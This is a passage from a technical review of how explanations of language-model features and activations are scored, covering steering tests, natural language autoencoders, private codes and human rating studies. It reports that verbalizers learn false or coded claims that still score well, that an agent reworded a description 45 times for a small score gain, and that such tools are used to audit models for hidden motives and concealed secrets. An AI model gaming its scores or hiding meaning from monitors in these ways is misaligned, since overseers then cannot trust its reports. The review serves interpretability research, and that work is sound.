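*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do SAE research, found a similar gap. Four agents chose features whose activations correlated with Portuguese text, but amplifying those features produced no Portuguese on any of six prompts. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that removing the output score from its procedure for choosing features made little difference to how well the features steered the model. It is therefore unsettled how well the inputs that activate a feature predict its effect on the output, and the answer probably depends on the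 layer and on how researchers select features.

### Length and the judge

The intervention score doesn't penalize length directly. An explanation's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the score is the sum of each token's gain in log-probability. Filler words are about equally probable after either text and add almost nothing, so "words broadly related to reputation" would score about as well as "reputation".

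Each wrong guess also lowers the score only a little. If the right phrase's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.2, it adds 5.3 to the score, while each competing phrase's probability falls to about 0.8 of its original value, which subtracts 0.22. On this simplified calculation, a list of one right guess and four wrong ones would score 4.4. With nineteen wrong guesses it would score 1.1, so very long lists do worse here than in detection with random negatives.

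An easier way to raise the score is to quote the promoted tokens. Language models tend to repeat words they have just read, so the scorer may assign a higher probability to a list of words from the altered text than to an accurate summary of them. The explainer can easily write such a list because its evidence is the tokens that gained the most probability.

The scorer's general preference for some phrases is less of a problem. If it assigns a higher probability to "fruits and vegetables" than to "legumes" after any text, subtracting the two log-probabilities cancels the preference. The multiple-choice test doesn't correct for the judge's preferences in this way. If the judge tends to pick the most striking set of texts, nearly any description of a feature with an unusually vivid effect will pass. Choosing the comparison features at random balances out this bias on average, but not for an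 individual feature.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared their judge with three graduate students on 100 features, and the judge passed a standard statistical test of whether it could replace them. Other judges may be less reliable. *Steering LLMs?* describes cases where the judge in AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, gave 0 to labels that were close to the topic of the generated text or even matched it.

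### Unnatural activations

Amplification can push a feature to values it never reaches on ordinary text, and its effect at those values may differ in kind. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a Qwen feature whose strongest examples were disclaimers about being an AI. When they asked the model about its identity, 87.5% of its ordinary answers contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative, philosophical voice, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the disclaimers disappeared entirely. The explanation "AI self-disclaimers" could therefore score higher at one strength and "philosophical reflection" at another. In a Gemma model, a similar switch from disclaimers to a collective "we" left the text coherent.

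Interventions of equal strength can still damage the text to different degrees. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. A trial with 0.5 and 1 gave similar scores but more degenerate text. The usual automatic checks can miss such damage because they test for loops and abnormal lengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings in which these checks detected no degeneration, although word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level.

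One comparison used interventions that changed the activation vector's length and direction by the same amount. Suppressing the three Qwen features together produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions, while random directions did so in 6 of 2,400. A random direction of the same size therefore disrupts the output too little to be a good control for damage. Matching interventions by KL divergence is better because it measures the change in the output, but a description should still be tested at several intervention strengths.

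Even a clean result supports only a limited conclusion. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that steering identifies a way to control a concept, which is less than showing that the model itself represents the concept as a variable and uses it. Golimblevskaia and colleagues avoid amplification by estimating what a feature contributes at its natural activation. For an output token y, the estimate is

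a · (d · J · u_y),

where a is the activation, d is the direction that the feature adds, u_y is the output vector for y, and J is a linear approximation of the layers in between. The explainer then sees the output tokens that the feature influenced. The approximation holds attention patterns fixed, however, so it misses any effect that works by changing them.

### Effects that appear only in rare contexts

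Averaging over prompts can hide an effect that appears only in a particular context. If an explanation gains 5 on one of the 30 scoring prompts and nothing on the others, its score is only 0.17. Paulo and colleagues reduce this problem by using prompts that naturally activate the feature. An open-ended prompt such as "I think" might never reveal that the "war" feature is meant for business news, or that the "don't stop" feature matters only after a negation. Eight-token continuations are also too short to show an effect on how a paragraph ends.

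*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests explanations one prompt at a time. The explainer predicts, in fixed wording, how a given intervention will change the output on a given text, and the score is the share of predictions that exactly match the result. A trained Llama-3.1-8B correctly predicted its own outputs 64% of the time, up from 8% before training, and a trained Qwen3-8B reached 83%. Vague predictions score zero, and researchers can choose prompts from rare contexts. But each explanation covers only one intervention on one text, so it doesn't provide the general description of a feature that the other methods try to score.

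## Reconstruction scoring by recovering an activation from its description

The methods described so far check a description of one unit against many texts. They can't score an explanation of a single activation, meaning the whole vector at one token of one text, because it covers no other texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues test such an explanation by having a second model rebuild the vector from the words. Chalnev (2026) independently arrived at nearly the same scheme in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The scheme is attractive because nobody needs to know what the activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

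### The round trip

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two altered copies of the model under study:

- The **verbalizer** turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt.
- The **reconstructor** turns the text back into a vector. It is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that the activation came from, with a learned linear map and offset at the end.

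Write h for the activation, z for the text and R(z) for the rebuilt vector. The loss is

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

averaged over many activations and over the texts that the verbalizer samples for each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 first. They report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 is no better than always answering h̄.

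The reconstructor learns to reduce the reconstruction error by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns to reduce the same error by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The score is therefore also the training signal, which makes gaming especially likely.

This process can't start from unaltered copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never received a mid-layer activation as an input token and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would use to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

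The loss doesn't require readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some explanations became garbled while FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from the warm-started verbalizer's wording together prevent this.

### Right themes, wrong specifics

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests with known answers to find out whether explanations improve along with FVE. On NLAs for three Claude models, results improved as FVE rose, though some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on a classification test. This NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests. The three models differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but this result is odd if FVE measures informativeness.

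The researchers also point out that a language model with the original text would probably do well on all five tests. There is some evidence that NLAs are useful beyond that. Auditors with NLAs uncovered a model's hidden motive more often than auditors without them. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used an NLA to describe how the activations of models that conceal a secret word differ from those of the original model. The descriptions revealed the word in most cases.

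Later in training, FVE can keep improving while the explanations become less useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on the small model Qwen3-8B for 500 iterations. Scores on every test improved sharply in the first 100. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations got worse at revealing the historical period of a book excerpt and at naming a plausible technique behind an answer to a maths problem.

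The explanations also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims about the input text and judge whether each was true. Claims about the theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and the false claims were usually related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while FVE rose.

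The researchers tested whether the reconstructor could separate true claims from false ones by deleting claims one at a time and measuring how much the error grew. Deleting a true claim increased the error more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim that was related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. But the results for individual texts were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier". Claims are also more likely to be true if they recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

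Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for their themes and confirming anything important by another method. Anthropic adds the more serious caveat that explanations that invent quotations may also invent claims about the model's reasoning. Anyone can check a quotation against the text, but claims about reasoning are much harder to check.

### Why vagueness costs and falsehood doesn't

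A short derivation explains most of this. Suppose the reconstructor is as good as it could possibly be. For a given text z, the answer with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the activations for which the verbalizer writes z, or E[h | z]. The total variance splits into two parts:

E‖h − h̄‖² = E‖h − E[h | z]‖² + E‖E[h | z] − h̄‖².

The first part is the loss that remains. Substituting it into the definition of FVE gives

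best possible FVE = E‖E[h | z] − h̄‖² / E‖h − h̄‖².

This is the variance of the average activation given the text, divided by the total variance. If the verbalizer writes the same text for every activation, the average given the text is always h̄ and the FVE is zero. The formula depends only on which activations go with which texts, not on what the texts mean, so it doesn't measure whether they are true.

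For example, let h be the activation of the "don't stop" feature alone, which equals 1 on 100 sequences and 0 on the other 9,900. Suppose the verbalizer writes a description whenever the description fits the sequence, and writes nothing otherwise. The best possible FVE is then the squared correlation between h and whether the description is written. The last row shows a false description that the verbalizer writes whenever the feature is active.

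| Text | Sequences that get this text | True? | Best possible FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact): "stop after don't or won't" | 100 | Yes | 1 |
| B (broad): "the word stop" | 400 | Yes | 0.24 |
| C (narrow): "stop after don't" | 60 | Yes | 0.60 |
| D (vague): "common words in everyday writing" | 8,000 | Yes | 0.003 |
| "A passage about teapots" | 100 | No | 1 |

D rightly scores almost zero. The sentence about teapots gets the maximum score, because the reconstructor only has to learn to map "teapots" to an activation of 1.

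Even D's low score comes from how the verbalizer uses it, not from its breadth. If the verbalizer wrote "common words in everyday writing" whenever the feature was active and "ordinary English prose" otherwise, the FVE would be 1. Both phrases would usually be true, and a human reader would learn nothing from either.

A real activation has thousands of dimensions, and FVE depends most on the directions that account for most of the variance. If the "don't stop" feature activates at a strength of 10 in 1% of sequences, it contributes a variance of about 1. A feature for a broad genre that activates at the same strength in half of all sequences contributes 25. If the two directions are at right angles, a text that reveals the genre raises FVE 25 times as much as one that reveals the "don't stop" feature, so the score favours themes over rare details. Bazzani and Mossing suggest a similar reason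 for the decline in their test results: details useful to an auditor are replaced by details more useful for reconstruction.

Reconstruction scoring can also reward false details. Suppose an activation encodes a dynasty and whether the passage is about a trial or a war, but no names. A verbalizer that names one king for the trials and another for the wars will outscore one that writes "something about a dynasty", even if neither king appears in any of the passages. The choice of king indicates whether the passage is about a trial or a war, but a human reader has no way to know which king stands for which.

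Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general result. Let V be the verbalizer and let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of texts. Apply σ to everything V writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading. Then

(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V,

so every reconstruction score is unchanged. A person who reads the relabelled text at face value gets different claims. No reconstruction score, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

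Experiments support the same conclusion as the proof, which shows what is possible but not what training tends to produce. Denamganaï cites an NLA that started from deliberately implausible explanations. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a standard NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard NLA. In a quick experiment described on an online forum in 2026, a researcher warm-started an NLA on quotations of the last 64 tokens instead of summaries. After reinforcement learning, its FVE was 0.67, the same as for a comparable standard NLA. The quotations it produced were mostly invented, though often on the right subject.

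### Changing one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests individual claims in explanations from a public NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. The score is a cosine, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the explanations reached 0.84. Squaring this gives about 0.7, which is in the usual range for FVE. For each of 1,517 specific claims, a language model rewrote the explanation, changing only that claim to an alternative. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the change lowers the score by more than a threshold.

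| Threshold | Share of specific claims that are grounded |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

At the middle threshold, flipping any one of the other 98% of claims made little difference. Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because reconstruction is not very sensitive. A control test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. When one language model made the edits, it often rewrote more than the target claim, which inflated the apparent grounding about sevenfold. The model used for the final figures made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

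Cruder changes to the explanations show what the score does depend on:

| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Mask the function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Mask the content words | 0.04 |

Dingeto concludes that a description's score depends mainly on its gist. Many of the specific facts seem to be missing from the activation itself. Linear probes, simple classifiers that read an activation directly, recovered specific facts only about a third as well as they recovered the gist.

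A second forum experiment from 2026 seems to contradict this, but the two results are probably compatible. In the second experiment, the author swapped all the names, numbers and quotations in each explanation for others of the same kind, and FVE on Anthropic's public NLAs fell by 0.39. Rewriting the topic and style but keeping the names lowered it by only 0.10. If several names indicate the same theme, flipping one leaves the others in place, but swapping them all changes the theme, as in a forum example where the swap turned Bing Maps into a payment service. A false name can therefore still help the reconstructor identify what the text is about.

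If so, a reader of these explanations should be able to tell the subject of a text but not its details. Denamganaï tested this on about 95 conversations with each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and eight rivals with one or two claims altered, for example with "copyright" in place of "trademark". A judge then tried to pick the true account, using only the NLA's explanation. The result is a gain,

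(score − floor) / (1 − floor),

where the score is the share of rivals that the true account beats and the floor is the score with another conversation's explanation. The gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. With the transcript instead of the explanation, it was 92% to 100%. When the rivals were accounts of other conversations, so that the subject alone was enough, readers of Qwen's activations and explanations had gains of 58% to 74%.

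Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a question, which can't be determined from the transcript. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint.

### Private codes

False details can produce a good reconstruction if they happen to suggest the right theme. Dingeto found another way to get one in small models trained on made-up stories, where the true content of every activation is known exactly. Each story mentions a name, a place and an object, and the activation is taken after these but before the story's activity and ending. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The explanation, which scored 0.94, placed her at a market with a mirror and described her later painting and finding a shell.

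| Claim | True? | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
| paint | No | 0.14 |
| shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depends on three false claims and hardly on the true one. "Paint" matters most, although the activity comes later in the story and the activation can't contain it. Training the verbalizer and the reconstructor together has made "market" and "mirror" stand for something else, like "teapots" in the earlier table. Dingeto calls this a private code and found such codes in all five standard training runs.

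Replacing the reconstructor exposes coded claims. Dingeto trained an independent reconstructor that had never received the first pair's explanations as input. The share of coded claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims kept their effect, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse. This is the most useful check in the section for anyone who reports a reconstruction score, because it doesn't require knowing what the activation contains.

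The evidence for private codes in larger models is mixed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their explanations, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French. FVE fell only slightly, so the exact wording carries little hidden information. But these changes preserve false claims, so a code like the one in Mia's story could survive them. Denamganaï swapped the reconstructors of two public NLAs, which is closer to Dingeto's test. Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's own on Qwen's explanations, but Qwen's reconstructor did worse than Gemma's own on Gemma's explanations.

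Dingeto's remedy is to train the model under study so that simple probes can always read chosen content from its activations. On story models trained this way, new NLAs described that content truthfully and developed no codes. On Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the share of the NLA's stated words that were true rose from 0.06 to 0.44. The method protects only content chosen in advance, and applying it to a finished model requires further training.

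The score is also easy to attack deliberately. On Pythia-160M, replacing a true word with a random false one lowered the score by 0.173. Choosing the false word that lowered the score least reduced the drop to 0.022, so an attacker can avoid about 87% of the penalty for a false word.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give a philosophical version of the objection. They imagine an explanation with two clauses. The first lists the state's triggers, apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". The second says that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The first clause is enough to pick the state out, while the second characterizes it by giving its purpose and role in the model's behavior. If the first clause is enough to rebuild the vector, then deleting the second, or replacing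 it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, lowers the reconstruction score little or not at all.

By the derivation above, a clause adds to the best possible FVE only if it separates activations that the rest of the text does not distinguish. If softening bad news and quoting someone's apology produce different activations, a clause that distinguishes them will raise the score, but any other wording that made the same distinction would raise it equally. Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion experiment in the same way. Related false claims mattered more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to how close a claim brings it to the right vector. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing.

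Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have a causal check that goes some way towards answering this. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it". At the line break, the explanation mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model already planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference,

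Δ = R(edited text) − R(original text).

They then scaled Δ and added it to the model's activation at the line break. When the scale was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model mostly rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Since the edited text contains "mouse", Δ might just make that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt gave a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model almost always answered with an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, the resulting Δ produced more odd answers than a random vector. But the model's behavior in this setting is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the model's public version.

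These are real effects on behavior, which FVE alone can't establish. But Δ comes from two texts and a reconstructor, not from the original activation. It could push the model towards "mouse" even if the activation had contained no plan to write "rabbit". Šekrst and Geld similarly argue that Δ in the reward experiment may act like an extra instruction that penalizes even numbers. The result would then show that the state affects the choice, but not that it is a belief about rewards.

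They propose three conditions for treating an explanation as evidence. Researchers should test some characterizing claims in a way that the verbalizer's training couldn't have adapted to, such as an intervention. Identifying and characterizing claims should be reported separately. The standard of proof should be higher when an error would do more harm, with the error rate on checkable claims used as a minimum estimate for the others. But they acknowledge that independent checks are scarcest for hidden goals and deception, which people most want NLAs to find.

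### Adding a reward for truth

If reconstruction doesn't reward truth, an obvious remedy is to reward it separately. On its own, though, a reward for truth invites vagueness. Denamganaï notes that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, and measures the informativeness of a true explanation as

I = −log μ,

where μ is the share of activations of which it is true. For a sequence that contains "don't stop", all four descriptions in the running example are true. In bits, D is worth 0.3, B 4.6, A 6.6 and C 7.4. C comes first because an explanation of one activation has nothing to miss: "stop after don't" is too narrow for the feature but right for this sequence. The teapot sentence is false and so gets no credit. This is a better ordering than FVE gives, but someone has to judge which activations each text is true of.

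Bazzani and Mossing kept the reconstruction reward and added a language-model judge that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they applied the judge throughout training, the explanations became "vague and hedgy". They then used it only for the final 50 iterations. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and results on most other tests changed little, but the explanations became worse at revealing concepts that the researchers had inserted into the model's activations.

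The forum experiment on names used a simpler reward, the share of names and numbers in the explanation that appear word for word in the source text. Over 800 training steps, this share rose from 12% to 42% while FVE stayed at about 0.42, so the false names were evidently not needed for that level of reconstruction. But because the reward is a share, a verbalizer could also raise it by giving one safe name instead of ten doubtful ones.

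## Human ratings and human prediction tasks

Rewarding true explanations requires a judge, and most of the methods described so far use a language model. But people are the intended readers of explanations, so many researchers treat human judgment as the standard that automated scores should match.

In a rating task, people see a description next to inputs that activate the unit and judge how well it fits them. In a prediction task, they use the description to predict which new inputs will activate the unit, or how the model will behave, and the researcher checks their predictions.

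### What each task measures

A test that shows raters only activating inputs measures only recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is perhaps the most common way to evaluate neuron explanations, usually with the most strongly activating inputs.

The simplest prediction task offers a choice between two inputs, one that activates the unit and one that doesn't. Suppose a person picks whichever input fits the description, and guesses if both fit or neither does. The expected share of correct answers is

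R·S + ½·[R·(1 − S) + (1 − R)·S] = ½(R + S),

where R is recall and S is specificity. This equals the balanced accuracy used in detection. For the "don't stop" feature, people who apply each description perfectly would produce these scores:

| Description | Rating, all activating texts | Rating, strongest texts only | Two-choice prediction, random negatives | Two-choice prediction, hard negatives |
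|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact): "stop after don't or won't" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (broad): "the word stop" | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| C (narrow): "stop after don't" | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D (vague): "common words in everyday writing" | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Raters give D full marks because every activating text contains common words. In the prediction task, D also fits most of the non-activating texts, so people usually have to guess. The prediction task reveals B's flaw only if the non-activating texts contain "stop".

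### Rating scales and automated scores

Most rating scales have more than two levels, so a rater can give D a lower score for being vague. Paulo and colleagues gave people four options: the explanation is unrelated to the text, is vaguely related to it, is incomplete but present in it, or describes the activation of the tokens. Many raters would probably put D in the second category. B is harder to judge because a rater might notice that every "stop" follows "don't" or "won't" and call B incomplete, but would have no other uses of "stop" to check this against.

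The raters scored 81 explanations on a total of 700 texts, with at least five texts per explanation. The rank correlation between the average human rating and the automated score was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding.

With only 81 explanations, the 95% interval around 0.69 runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.79, so the order of the top three could be due to chance. The gap between fuzzing and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance. Fuzzing also has an advantage, because both the human raters and the fuzzing scorer judge whether a description fits particular tokens. The correlation is good evidence that fuzzing agrees with people about whether a description fits activating text, but much weaker evidence about false alarms. B could score well with both the human raters and fuzzing.

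In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3 Opus instead of human raters. It rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features from Claude 3 Sonnet, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature "cleanly identifies the activating text"). The paper calls the result specificity, but it measures how reliably the described concept is present when the feature is active, which this report calls recall.

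Strong activations nearly always fit the description, and weaker ones fit less well. For example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also activates weakly on other bridges and monuments. Relabeling it "bridges and famous landmarks" would raise many of the low ratings, but the new label would also cover a lot of text on which the feature is inactive. The rubric partly guards against labels as vague as D because it defines irrelevance relative to ordinary internet text, which D fits as well as it fits the text that activates the feature.

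Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found it harder to test the reverse, which is how reliably a feature activates on text that matches its description. Such text is hard to sample without bias, especially for abstract concepts. As a basic check, they confirmed that the bridge feature activates on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

### Experts judging whether explanations fit

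Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, asked three interpretability researchers to diagnose explanations of SAE features from Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, the experts could read activating texts from the whole activation range, explanations by three language models, and the fuzzing, detection and embedding scores. They then judged whether the explanations fit and, if not, whether the explainers had missed a pattern or the feature had no coherent pattern ("noisy activation").

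Experts took between 45 and 56 seconds on average to judge whether a feature's explanations fit. At that speed, one person would need more than 200 hours to judge all 16,384 features, so classifiers trained on the experts' labels labeled most of them.

Agreement between pairs of experts was moderate to substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 to 0.66 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from noisy ones. A single expert's verdict is therefore an unreliable standard for judging an automated score.

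The experts caught failures that the scores missed. Kim and colleagues compared the experts' judgments and the scores with reference labels for 233 features. A rule based only on automated measures found 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained. The individual experts, with help from their classifiers, found 67% to 87% of the noisy features. But they recognized only 55% to 75% of the well-explained features, compared with 84% for the rule.

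This comparison probably overstates how well the experts did. The rule accepted features with an average explanation score above 0.35, even though guessing gives 0.5. One of the researchers also decided the reference labels with help from a language model, so the labels aren't independent ground truth.

The experts' judgments also mostly reflected recall, because they saw no non-activating texts and two of the three gave the automated scores little or no weight. One expert wanted to type in new text to see whether the feature would activate, which would have turned the rating task into a prediction task.

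### Predictions from example images

The largest human prediction experiments used image models and no written descriptions. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations...* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people reference images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. People were right 92% of the time with photographs as references, and 82% with synthetic images optimized to activate the unit. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 replicated its findings.

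*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the task to 767 units in nine models, with more than 1,900 participants and 130,000 responses. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time, and newer or larger models were no easier to predict. The researchers released the responses so that others could develop automated substitutes for human participants.

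Both teams made the task easy by choosing test photographs from the extremes of the activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues report that performance "breaks down dramatically" when the test images have less extreme activations. So 80% accuracy on the easy version doesn't mean people could predict the unit's activation on an ordinary photograph.

These experiments measured whether people can pick up a unit's pattern from examples, not whether a sentence captures that pattern, so the percentages don't apply to written explanations. The design does apply, including the condition without references, which shows how well people do by guessing. The results also suggest a demanding baseline. Borowski and colleagues included photographs only for comparison, but the photographs were more useful than the synthetic images under study. Written descriptions should similarly be compared with a few activating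 texts, and should help people more than those texts do.

Experts in image models did no better than lay people at matching pictures, which takes little technical knowledge. This finding may also not carry over to natural language explanations, because applying a description such as "URLs containing query parameters" takes more knowledge.

### Predictions from written descriptions

Few studies have asked people to predict activations from written descriptions. The largest is the crowd study of image models by Oikarinen and colleagues. Raters saw a description and 15 images at a time, and selected the images that contained the described concept. They didn't know which images activated the neuron, so their selections worked as predictions. The researchers then correlated these predictions with the real activations.

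Human error was a serious problem. Even for clear concepts such as "lizard", raters gave the wrong answer for about 13% of images. If one rater applied description A to all 10,000 sequences in the running example with the same error rate, they would accept 87 of the 100 activating sequences, but also 1,287 of the other 9,900. The correlation would then be only 0.21, even if the description were perfect.

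Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used Bayes' rule to combine votes. If a concept appears in 1% of images, the probability that it is present in a given image is only 31% after two "yes" votes out of two and 75% after three out of three, whereas under a majority vote its presence would be taken as certain in both cases.

The study covered 1,000 descriptions, from five explanation methods applied to 100 neurons in each of two models. One-concept versions of linear explanations had the highest average correlation (0.19), followed by CLIP-Dissect (0.16). The other three methods, two of which use large language models to write detailed descriptions, had about 0.12. The researchers suspect that those detailed descriptions fit only the strongest activations. They also warn that crowd workers may favor simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge.

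They report that the crowd ranked the methods much as an automated evaluation with the image-text model SigLIP had. Some of this agreement was built in, because one of their two ways of combining votes started from SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept was present. The other started from the same probability for every image, and the order still matched exactly for one model. For the other model, one method rose from fourth place to second, but the margins of error were wide enough for this to be chance.

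For language models, He and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in which three people each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read a description and two texts with similar meanings, only one of which activated the feature, and picked the text more likely to activate it. Guessing would give 25 correct answers on average.

| Explainer | Average correct out of 50 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
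| Neuronpedia's default descriptions | 31.00 | 62% |
| Activation Oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations | 31.67 | 63% |
| GPT-5 | 37.33 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.67 | 81% |
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 87% |

The default descriptions scored poorly when similar texts served as hard negatives. By the formula above, if those descriptions fit every activating text, an accuracy of 62% would mean that they also fit 76% of the non-activating ones. SAEExplainer's lead of three answers over Claude could be chance with 50 features and three people, but its lead of nearly 13 answers over the default descriptions is too large to be chance.

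The order is almost the same as in the paper's automated generation test, which measured how often texts written from a description activate the feature. SAEExplainer came first and Claude second in all six combinations of model and layer, and GPT-5 came third in five. The similar order is to be expected, since both tests penalize descriptions that are too broad.

Human studies of output predictions are even rarer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had three graduate students match descriptions to texts a model generated with a feature amplified, but mainly to check their automated judge. Borowski and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in which people used explanations to predict a model's final decision, and positive results only slightly outnumbered inconclusive or negative ones. However, those experiments tested explanations of decisions rather than of individual units.

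### People as explainers

Explanations written by people provide a baseline for automated explainers. GPT-4's explanations did worse than human ones in OpenAI's 2023 project, but Paulo and colleagues later found little difference between the two sources. On 100 features, human explanations had median scores of 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for Llama 70b. Human explanations scored higher than the models' on simulation, with 0.36 against 0.29 for Llama and 0.30 for Claude.

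In a 2026 post, Parkhamchuk and Payne reported a much worse result for people. They had built an agent that could test hypotheses on new text and amplify features, and they compared it with *Delphi* and with human experts who had similar tools. Their summary gives the experts 58%, the agent 82% and *Delphi* 84%. But the first figure is for detection alone, while the other two are averages of three scores. The full results for the 27 features are as follows:

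| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| *Delphi* | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Compared like for like, the experts are 14 points behind the agent instead of 24. All 27 features came from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automated explanations and did the scoring.

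Parkhamchuk and Payne take the result as weak evidence that many SAE features have no clean explanation, which would keep any method from scoring much higher. Their examples suggest that scorer error is a simpler cause. For one feature, *Delphi* generated the description "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. An expert's description also included "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Any text that fits the first description also fits the second, and the two extra phrases are rare in random text. A scorer that applied both descriptions correctly would therefore have given them similar scores, even if the expert was wrong about the extra phrases. Most of the drop must come from how the scorer handled the longer description.

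The embedding scores support the same conclusion. Embedding scoring compares overall meaning without asking a language model to apply a rule, and the experts trailed by less than two points on it. Some expert descriptions also lost credit because they described a feature's effect on the output, which detection and fuzzing don't test.

The agent learned to write descriptions that scored well. In one run it reworded a description 45 times for a 2% gain, without investigating the feature further. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and *Delphi*.

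Human explanations also take time to collect. In a user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people described two image-model neurons from five images each, which took 25 minutes on average. The researchers discarded responses from people whose descriptions of both neurons were missing or very vague. This filtering was reasonable for their purpose, but it overstates how precisely people explain neurons.

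### Ways to raise a human score

A familiar phrase can fit the text that activates a unit but give little information about the unit itself. He and colleagues describe a feature that responds strongly to text about the Dart programming language. Neuronpedia's description was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A rater looking at Dart code could reasonably agree with it. But when a language model used that description to write a text about HTML, the feature's activation stayed at zero.

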